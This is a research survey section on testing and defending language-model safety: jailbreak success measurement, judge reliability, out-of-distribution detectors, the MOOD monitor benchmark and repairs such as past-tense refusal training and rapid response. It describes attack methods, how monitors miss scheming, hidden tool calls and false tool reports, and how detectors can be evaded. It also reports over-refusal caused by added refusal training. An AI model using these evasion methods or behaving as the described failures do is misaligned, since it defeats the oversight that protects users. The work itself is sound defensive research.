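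Prompts from real use show what attackers try, but they become outdated quickly, and developers train on them. Young's public set included 500 jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023. Chang and colleagues found benchmark prompts in their safety data, which included jailbreaks from real users and WildJailbreak, a synthetic set covered in a later section. Past conversations also provide little information about a language or tool that the model has only just gained.

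Ordinary rephrasings test whether a model refuses the meaning of a request or only its familiar wording. Addepalli and colleagues generated about 1,000 natural questions related to each of their 100 requests, without designing them to evade safeguards. GPT-4o had refused all 100 original requests, but at least one related question drew an unsafe answer for 89 of them, and at least one plain paraphrase did for 67. On average, 36 of the 1,000 related questions and 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases drew unsafe answers.

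These models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current ones from the rates. The judge also scored each answer against the new question, which may be less harmful than the original. Even so, the result shows that a model's refusal of one wording is weak evidence that it will refuse similar questions. Rephrasings are designed to stay close to normal use, so they tend to miss failures caused by unusual formats and deliberate tricks.

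Automated search uses one model to write prompts and keeps those that make the target model fail. If the search rewards only success, it tends to repeat one trick. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning improves an attacker's success rate but yields very similar prompts. Rainbow Teaming, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), addresses this by storing prompts in a grid, with axes such as risk category and attack style. A language model adapts a stored prompt to a different cell, and the new version replaces the prompt there if it gets a worse answer from the target. Prompts compete only within their own cell, so one successful trick can't displace all the others.

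The search still covers only the axes its designers chose. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) observes that earlier methods varied the category and style but not who was asking, and adds personas such as security experts and ordinary users. The detectors described in the next section, which flag inputs unlike the training data, may help identify other missing axes.

### Sampling more than once

A model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least ten answers per prompt. Turning off random sampling by lowering the temperature from the usual 1 to 0 reduced the average flip rate (a measure of how often models switched between refusing and complying) from 19.4% to 7.8%. But users will often use the model with random sampling on, so a test without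 it may not reflect the behavior they see.

Ten answers are still too few to catch rare failures. If a model answers a request harmfully with probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 10, this is 60%. A later section covers how to bound p when a test finds no harmful answers.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. If a tester counts a request as broken when any of its 25 answers is flagged, the tester will miscount about 40% of requests whose answers are all safe, since 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40. Vega and colleagues avoided this by requiring a minimum share of the 25 answers to be harmful, and used human labels to help set that share.

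### Judging the answers

Most studies use another model as the judge. Its precision is the share of the answers it flags that are really harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that a purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so they would find between 12 and 130 of 200 harmful answers.

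A tester who has human labels for a sample of answers can correct the rate:

true harmful rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

If Gao's classifier flagged 20% of answers, the corrected rate would be 20% × 0.835 ÷ 0.974, or about 17%. The correction was much larger in the study by Chang and colleagues, where a human audit reduced the average non-refusal rate from the judge's 52.8% to 27.8%.

The labelled sample has to come from the same kind of answers, because a judge's errors vary between attacks and models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. As a general estimate, this understates the judges' accuracy, because people labelled only answers that a different judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But the errors did affect the ranking of attacks, and in one comparison the attack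 that seemed most successful became the least successful after correction. That attack makes many attempts and keeps whatever the judge scores highest, so it also selects answers that the judge has wrongly scored as successes.

Agreement between judges is only limited evidence that they are right. When Chang and colleagues' two judges agreed, they matched the human label more than 91% of the time. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

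The style of an answer can mislead a judge too. When Gao put one refusal sentence in front of harmful answers, the chat-model judges changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. A model that begins with a refusal and then complies could therefore look safe. Testers also need to take particular care with languages they don't speak. Atil and colleagues had native speakers check samples of the judge's labels but had not found one for Swahili, so their Swahili results depend on labels that no native speaker had checked.

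### Ranking the failing cells

Cells can sensibly be ranked by how harmful the answers are, how far the failure rate exceeds the cell's plain baseline, and how likely real users are to produce such inputs. The definition of failure can change the order. Addepalli and colleagues found at least one successful related question for 89 of the 100 requests to GPT-4o, at least ten for 68 requests, and at least 100 for only eight. One success in 1,000 attempts could easily be a judging error, so the 68 requests with at least ten successes are stronger evidence of a gap. A request with 100 successes is probably more urgent, since ordinary users could come across a successful question by accident.

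Cells with few requests are hard to rank. If two of 24 requests fail, the rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 27%. The measured failure rates of the worst cells in a large grid also tend to be too high, because some of those cells rank among the worst by chance. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by using half of each model's answers to pick its most effective prompts and the other half to measure them. A tester can do the same before deciding which gaps to fix.

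### A map for one checkpoint

The resulting ranking describes one checkpoint, or saved version of a model. In an October 2026 study, Chang and colleagues examined how much of such a ranking would apply to another model trained in the same way. They used the 150 small models described earlier, built from 25 data recipes (pretraining corpora), three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds. A pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, while a post-training seed changes only the order of the post-training examples.

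Chang and colleagues correlated the models' rates of non-refusal prompt by prompt. With only 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise would keep even identical models from correlating perfectly. They corrected for this with

r_corrected = r ÷ √(ρ_a ρ_b)

where r is the raw correlation and ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's results agree with themselves across two halves of its answers. On the main recipe, for example, models from the same pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, which gives 0.984.

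| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other | Leads of 10–20 points between two attack templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data recipe, different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A model's failures were always enough to identify its pretraining run among all 75. Repeating a run with its original seed did not reproduce the same failures, and the resulting models correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in graphics processors' calculations accumulate during training.

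Chang and colleagues also tested whether the pattern was specific to their safety data. For three base models, they replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections. The correlation within a pretraining run exceeded the correlation across runs by 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original data, so the pattern does not depend on one safety set. But both figures come from comparing models trained on the same safety data, so they don't show how much a new safety set would change a given model's gaps.

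Judge errors don't seem to explain the pattern, since human labels on four of the models showed a similar but less precise difference. It is less certain whether the pattern holds for larger models. The difference also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but the study tested no models above one billion.

A developer should treat a map of gaps as specific to the checkpoint tested, though an old map is still a useful place to start. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke models from another run on the same data only about 7% less often. After a new pretraining run, the developer should fill the grid again before deciding which gaps matter most. The developer should also retest after further safety training on new examples, because the 0.984 correlation applies only to reordering the same examples.

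Comparisons of training data need the same caution. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the opposite order to the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe instead of one cut the standard error of a recipe's average failure rate from 3.44 to 1.99 percentage points.

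## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A test grid covers only the harms, languages and formats that its designers thought of. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can find inputs outside the grid because nobody has to describe the failure in advance. It scores each input by its difference from a reference set, usually part of the training data, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Developers can run a detector on real conversations or on the output of an automated search.

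Detectors usually rely on how predictable a text is, how far its activations lie from those of familiar texts, or how much several models disagree about it. None of these is quite the same as being unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch causes errors that better tuning can't remove. Most of the paper's experiments use image classifiers, but similar errors occur with text.

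### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. A base model's perplexity measures how unusual a text is compared with pretraining data, which may already contain plenty of encoded text and verse. Feng and colleagues wanted to measure distance from their safety data, so they fine-tuned a model on the safe conversations in their training set and used that model's perplexity.

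Perplexity is best at catching gibberish. Some jailbreaks use an optimiser to find a string of nearly random tokens, then append it to the prompt. A perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) caught every such prompt in its first test. It also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, and an attacker could usually get past the simplest version of the filter by making the optimiser favour predictable text. Many attacks are already readable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text, but not against one that produced readable text.

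Averaging over tokens can also hide a short anomaly in a long conversation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 190 tokens and 0.001 to each of ten others. Those ten tokens have a perplexity of 1,000 on their own, but the whole text has a perplexity of 2.7, compared with 2.0 if every token had a probability of 0.5. Scoring short windows of text reduces this problem, though the right window size and threshold may vary by topic.

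Some unfamiliar text is easy to predict, so perplexity can fail to detect it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it texts from other sources. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.909 on stories from Reddit but 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which is worse than guessing.

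### Mahalanobis distance

A detector can also compare activations. It records the activations for each text in the reference set, then calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text with activations z is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Suppose there are only two activations. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes

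D = √[(a² − 1.8ab + b²) ÷ 0.19]

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is ordinary on its own, but the combination is unusual because one activation is high while the other is low.

This distance misleads when the model has not learned to represent the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because nothing in training had required the classifier to tell cats from dogs. A guard model that has learned only to separate safe from unsafe conversations may likewise fail to represent whether a tool call succeeded.

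Irrelevant variation can also hide the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one kind of image worked less well for others. Ren and colleagues partly solved the problem without such examples by subtracting each text's distance to a broad sample of web text from its score. This raised the AUROC for the CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828.

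Attackers can adapt to this kind of detector too. In image experiments, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that detection fell from 100% to 0% once the attacker optimised against a distance detector, even without knowing its parameters.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If the models learned different rules that agree on the training data, their outputs may differ on an unfamiliar input. Suppose five guard models estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe at 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.60. The average is only 0.15. Feng and colleagues used the highest score instead, so that one model's high estimate is enough to flag a conversation.

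Checking whether several models disagree fails to detect unfamiliar inputs when the models make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with five random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. All 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data but scored unfamiliar answers differently, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Even ensembles built from separate pretraining runs shared errors, such as giving high scores to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question.

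Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers. Agreement within an ensemble built from a single pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that an input resembles the training data, although such an ensemble takes less compute to train than one whose members are pretrained separately.

A single guard model's uncertainty is no better as a substitute. It may be high for a familiar but ambiguous request, or low for an input unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they set the threshold on uncertainty scores to accept 95% of familiar examples, more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar data set and more than 92% from another also passed. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that every public guard model they tested was badly calibrated on at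 least one unfamiliar input format, with an average gap of more than 30 points between confidence and accuracy.

### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which Feng and colleagues published in May 2026, is the fullest comparison of these detectors on language-model failures. Public guard models have been trained on large safety collections, so testing one fairly would require new kinds of failure. Developers would then probably add those failures to the next version's training data, and the benchmark would soon be out of date. The restricted training set mentioned earlier avoids both problems.

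That set contains about 85,000 labelled conversations. Its prompts come from a public collection, and a language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harm. The seven excluded failures are:

- Jailbreaks, in which the assistant answers a disguised harmful request.
- False tool reports, in which the assistant claims that a failed call succeeded or pretends to have a tool that does not exist.
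- Hidden tool calls, in which the assistant secretly does something harmful, such as sending a user's data to a third party.
- Insecure code, in which the assistant writes software with security flaws.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
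- Controlling behaviour, in which the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

The last three sets pair familiar prompts with new answers. Feng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the training data for the excluded failures. It flagged at most 4% of conversations for every type except controlling behaviour, for which it flagged 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to the checking model's mistakes, but controlling behaviour may be less novel than the other types.

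For every method, they set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. They then measured recall on each set of bad conversations. To combine a guard model with a detector, they added the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so unfamiliar failures did not affect the choice. The table gives the recall of monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

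| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
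| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row. Adding both detectors raises average recall on the seven unfamiliar failures alone from 31.3% to 39.2%. The improvement on jailbreaks is large enough to be useful, but the combined monitor still misses nearly all the insecure code and both kinds of tool-call deception, including the earlier example of an assistant that reports a failed call as a success.

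An ensemble of five guard models averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model, because its members gave highly correlated scores. Feng and colleagues also prompted an instruction-tuned model to score its certainty that each conversation was acceptable. Adding that score to the guard model's raised the average to 41.2%.

Perplexity did well on sycophancy because flattering words appear throughout the answer. A false tool report may differ from an honest one in only a few tokens, so averaging over all tokens weakens the signal. To understand the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B, in two dimensions. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers also lay near this line, while insecure code and tool-call deception lay far from it. Yet adding the detector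 raised that model's recall on insecure code only from 0% to 3.2%, so clear separation on a plot does not guarantee useful detection.

The benefit also depends on the choice of activations, the model and the threshold. The 44.8% average for Mahalanobis distance comes from the guard model's activations at the last token. Averaging each activation over all tokens, taking its highest value, or using the original pretrained model gave 39.3% to 40.6%. Using both detectors raised the average by 5.3 to 7.5 points on four of the other five models, but by only 0.4 points on Gemma 2 27B, which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained with unsuitable settings. With a stricter threshold of 0.5% false positives, the gain on Gemma 2 9B shrank to 1.8 points.

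MOOD tests classifiers on finished conversations that contain a bad answer. It does not measure how often a model would write such an answer, so better recall on MOOD means better monitoring but not necessarily a safer model.

### Harmless but unfamiliar inputs

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues tested harmless unfamiliar ones by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. A service that used the Mahalanobis detector to block messages would be almost useless to Swahili speakers.

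Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set reduced the false-positive rate for the guard model with Mahalanobis distance from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The covariance matrix probably explains why so few examples had such a large effect. Suppose familiar texts have a standard deviation of σ in some direction, and a new kind of text lies at a distance d from the mean in that direction. If the new kind makes up a small share ε of the updated reference set, its distance changes from d/σ to roughly

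d ÷ √(σ² + εd²)

With σ = 1, d = 100 and 20 new texts among 40,000, the distance falls from 100 to about 41. A small group of texts can therefore make a whole region count as familiar.

That is convenient for harmless text, but harmful Swahili conversations may also move closer to the reference set, leaving only the guard model to catch them. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall does not rule this out. Before marking a language or format as familiar, a developer should check that the guard model can recognise harm in it.

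### From flags to training data

These results suggest a way to use a detector for data curation. Feng and colleagues propose adding harmless anomalies back to the training data once someone has confirmed that they are harmless. Extended to harmful conversations, the process becomes a loop:

1. Run the detector on new conversations and flag those that score above the threshold.
2. Have reviewers decide whether each flagged request is harmful and whether the model's answer was acceptable.
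3. Label the conversation and record what made it unusual, such as its language, format or use of tools.
4. Add harmless conversations to the detector's reference set and to the guard model's safe examples. Add harmful ones to the guard model's unsafe examples, and use any request that the underlying model handled badly to write new safety training examples.
5. Refit the detector, reset its threshold on fresh safe conversations and repeat.

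Reviewing flagged conversations takes most of the effort. Suppose a service has a million conversations and one in 1,000 contains a failure. A monitor with 40% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 400 failures and 9,990 safe conversations, so reviewers would read about 25 safe conversations for every failure. Grouping similar flags would save work, since one decision may cover hundreds of conversations in the same new format. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because otherwise they will never see the kinds of failure the detector misses, such as insecure code.

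The underlying model may handle an unfamiliar request well, so a flag alone does not show that it has a coverage gap. To check, the developer can send the model variations of the request and sample several answers to each, as in the test grid.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this loop. Its guard model, a small classifier based on GPT-2, flags prompts that are far from both the safe and the unsafe training examples, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. Each flagged prompt triggered a small update to the guard model. The model reached its best performance on held-out prompts of the same kind after a median of two updates, although encoded and translated prompts took longer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about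 85% on ordinary prompts.

The detection rate is much higher than in MOOD partly because the task was easier. Yang and colleagues had trained the model on about 17,000 other jailbreak prompts to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Such training may not help detect very different failures. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unseen" class, it put bottles and cans in that class but struggled with hamsters and mice.

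The updates in *AdaptiveGuard* also used only real jailbreaks, so the experiment does not show what happens when a harmless prompt triggers an update. Yang and colleagues also did not test harmless requests in the same unusual formats. A guard model trained only on harmful encoded prompts could easily learn to block all encoded text. Human review and harmless examples in each new format should reduce that risk.

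### Training on more kinds of failure

A guard model trained on enough kinds of failure might learn to recognise new ones without a separate detector. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of MOOD's test sets into the training data.

They first trained seven guard models, adding a different test set to each one's training data. Some of the improvement came from similarities between the sets. For example, adding hidden tool calls raised Gemma 2 9B's recall on false tool reports from 0.6% to 28.4%. To separate this effect from any benefit of variety, they compared two methods for each failure. The union counts a conversation as caught if any of the six models trained on one of the other failures flags it. The all-but-one model is a single guard model trained on all six other failures. Both can benefit from a similar training set, but only the all-but-one model can learn from the combination.

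| Test set | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

On Gemma 2 9B, combining the failures clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. For other failures, it made little difference or did slightly worse than the union. Results on scheming improved on all six base models, but other results were less consistent. On Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, the all-but-one model caught 7.3% of false tool reports, while the union caught 27.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with only some failures and that developers should not rely on it alone.

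The comparison is probably biased against variety, though, because each model in the union has its own 1% false-positive limit. The six together could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. On the other hand, the all-but-one model trains on more added examples than any single model in the union, so its advantage on scheming could come partly from the number of examples.

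The all-but-one models did better than the original guard model on all seven failures. Their average recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original model with both detectors. The two tool-call sets account for much of that difference because they resemble each other, but recall on scheming was also 30 points higher than with the detectors. The detectors had higher recall on jailbreaks (70.0% against 61.2%), and neither approach caught more than 2% of the insecure code. A developer who has examples of several failures should therefore train on them and keep a detector for failures that none of the examples resemble.

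## Adding examples to close a known gap

When testing shows that a model answers harmful requests in some unfamiliar form, the obvious fix is to write examples in that form and train the model on them. This often works on requests that closely resemble the examples. It is harder to make the fix work on other forms, or to keep the model from refusing harmless requests that look similar.

### Questions about the past

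In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that models often answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse if the requests are rephrased as questions about the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests this way, up to 20 times each, and counted an attack as successful if any rewrite drew a harmful answer. According to a GPT-4 judge, success rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The extra attempts explain only part of the increase for GPT-4o, since a single rewrite worked for 57% of the requests.

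Harmful requests phrased as questions about the future succeeded less often than those phrased as questions about the past, at 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Many questions about history are innocent, so a good fix must not make models refuse them.

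To close the gap, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions made from 50 of the requests, each answered with the same one-sentence refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. They added different amounts of ordinary conversations so that refusals made up 2%, 5%, 10% or 30% of the training set. Since every mix contained the same 394 refusals, the 5% mix had 394 ÷ 0.05 = 7,880 examples in total.

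| Share of refusals | Implied size of the mix | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,700 | 19,306 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,880 | 7,486 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,940 | 3,546 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 1,313 | 919 | 0% | 61% |

Each of the 50 test requests is worth two percentage points, so the mixes with 5%, 10% and 30% refusals did equally well against the attack. Over-refusal, measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics, kept rising with the share of refusals. Going above 5% made the model less useful for no visible gain in safety. The 2% mix is arguably the best of the four, and it beat Llama 3 8B on both measures (27% attack success and 19% over-refusal). The best share may lie between 2% and 5%, a range nobody tested.

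The experiment can't show whether the share of refusals or the number of ordinary conversations matters more, because both changed at once. The single stock refusal may also have added to the over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this more directly by replacing a stock refusal with 15 different phrasings and keeping the explanation that followed it. The resulting models answered more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but models trained on the explanation alone did better still.

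The 50 test requests were new, but their form of phrasing wasn't, because the same model had rewritten the training and test requests using the same instructions. The results therefore show that refusing questions about the past carried over to new topics, but not whether it carried over to other kinds of rewording. Testing the fine-tuned models on questions about the future would have been an easy way to find out.

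The over-refusal test has a similar weakness. Its harmless requests shared topics with the harmful ones but were not questions about the past. A model could do well on this test and still refuse to explain how a historical crime happened. A developer who repeats the experiment should put harmless past-tense questions, with helpful answers, in the training set and different ones in the test set.

### Newer models

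No one seems to have published a repeat of the past-tense test on the text models of 2026. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's first reasoning models and found attack success rates of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, although the answers were often less detailed. Developers have since had two years to add suitable examples, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

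Tests of other attacks suggest that developers close well-known gaps while leaving others open. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried three famous prompts that give the model a persona without rules. These worked on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than asking plainly did (7% and 5%). Luo and Han think that developers had trained the models to resist fixed personas. But the best attack that disguised a request as another kind of task succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4. This attack had 36 attempts per request and the personas had five, but asking plainly 36 times succeeded on only 8% and 6% of requests.

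Attack success rates vary widely among more recent models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 commercial models and measured rates from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn conversations. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 3% to 25% when the attacker could continue the conversation. Developers who test a repair only with single prompts could easily leave such failures in place.

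A later version of a model does not always keep an earlier version's resistance to an attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a simple persuasion attack succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 but 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Tests of a new version should therefore cover gaps that earlier repairs had closed.

### How far a repair reaches

In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of added refusals changes with distance from the training examples. They fine-tuned three models on 47 jailbreak prompts, repeating them until each model had seen 1,600 examples, and sampled ten answers to each of 2,999 other prompts from the same public collection. The average refusal rate rose from 29.9% to 80.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 12.1% to 85.6% for Mistral 7B and from 28.5% to 73.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

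For each test prompt p, they calculated its distance from the nearest training prompt q:

z(p) = min over q of ‖φ(p) − φ(q)‖

Here φ is a summary of the original model's activations while it reads the prompt. All three models refused less often as z increased. This pattern appeared with three ways of summarising the activations, but its strength varied enormously between them, so z is not a standard unit that a developer can look up.

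The averages probably overstate how well the repair generalises. Wang and colleagues picked about 87% of the test prompts because they were close to training prompts, and only 384 at random. A more varied test set would contain more prompts far from the training set, so refusal rates should be lower. Their statistical model fits the refusal rate after training rather than the increase from before training, so some of the slope could come from prompts that the original model already refused more often.

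The side effects looked small. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than two points, and the models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests. But those requests were plainly worded, so the refusal test could not show whether the models had started refusing harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues also use distance in a mathematical model of the contest between testers and developers. They assume that each training example protects every prompt within a distance ε of it. In their simplest case, the tester has five attack variants, evenly spaced around a circle of circumference 1, and uses one per round. After each round, the developer trains on that variant and can add one new example by moving an existing one a third of the way around the circle.

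A move of 1/3 lands 1/15 away from the variant at 2/5. If ε is below 1/15, the new example protects none of the tester's other variants, and the tester succeeds five times. If ε is 0.08, slightly more than 1/15, the new examples protect variants that the tester hasn't used yet, and the tester succeeds only three times. Prompts do not lie on a circle, but generated examples also help only if they are close to what attackers will try next.

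Adding refusals can also make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three open models to imitate o1-mini's refusals of about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. On a different multilingual benchmark, all three became easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Training on many examples in roughly the right form doesn't guarantee a safer model, so the developer has to test the result on prompts from another source.

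### Rapid response

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak usually has only a few examples of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn each example into many variants, then used the variants to update a guard model that screens prompts before the main model sees them.

They tested six attack strategies, such as encoding a request, hiding it in a writing or coding task, and approaching it gradually over several turns. For each strategy, the procedure was as follows:

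1. Collect one or more successful jailbreaks.
2. Ask a language model to summarise the strategy and apply it to other harmful requests, until there are 1,000 variants.
3. Fine-tune the guard model on the jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from real users.
4. Reset the guard model's threshold so that it refuses as many of the training prompts as before.

The fourth step matters because a guard model can always catch more jailbreaks by blocking more of everything. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, to protect GPT-4o and two open models. With one example of each strategy, average attack success fell by 99.6% on new prompts using those strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies. These reductions are relative, so if an attack had worked 30% of the time, it would now work about 0.1% of the time in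 its original version and 1.9% in an altered one.

The altered jailbreaks were similar to the originals. For example, the observed encoded requests used two encodings, and the altered ones used a third. The 93.6% figure is therefore good evidence that the guard model can handle variations of a known jailbreak, but not that it would recognise a new type. To test that, the developer would need to exclude one type of jailbreak from training and evaluate the model on this held-out attack family.

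Peng and colleagues also tried simpler uses of the variants, such as having a language model write text-matching rules to block them. With one example per strategy, these rules cut attack success on the original strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they were much less effective against altered versions. The fine-tuned guard model had evidently learned more than a list of suspicious phrases.

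After fine-tuning on the observed jailbreaks without any variants, jailbreaks using the original and altered strategies succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the training set included 1,000 variants per strategy. With fewer variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the existing examples until the training set was the same size, so the improvement must come from the variety of the examples and not from additional training.

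The quality of the variants mattered too, though less. Switching from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the remaining attack success by about 40%, though the trend in between was uneven. Even a fairly capable generator makes mistakes. One published variant was meant to ask for help with a weapon but instead asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. A guard model trained on such prompts as jailbreak examples could learn to block harmless ones, so developers should check that each variant still makes a harmful request.

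After the update, the guard model refused ordinary prompts only slightly more often. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection, which had already been filtered to remove inappropriate material. As with *AdaptiveGuard*, the tests included no harmless prompts in the same unusual formats as the jailbreaks.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. Peng and colleagues assume that a reliable judge can find harmful answers afterwards, even if it is too slow or expensive to check every answer before the user sees it. They acknowledge that rapid response is a poor defence when a single answer could cause great harm. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or tries a new jailbreak on something minor first.

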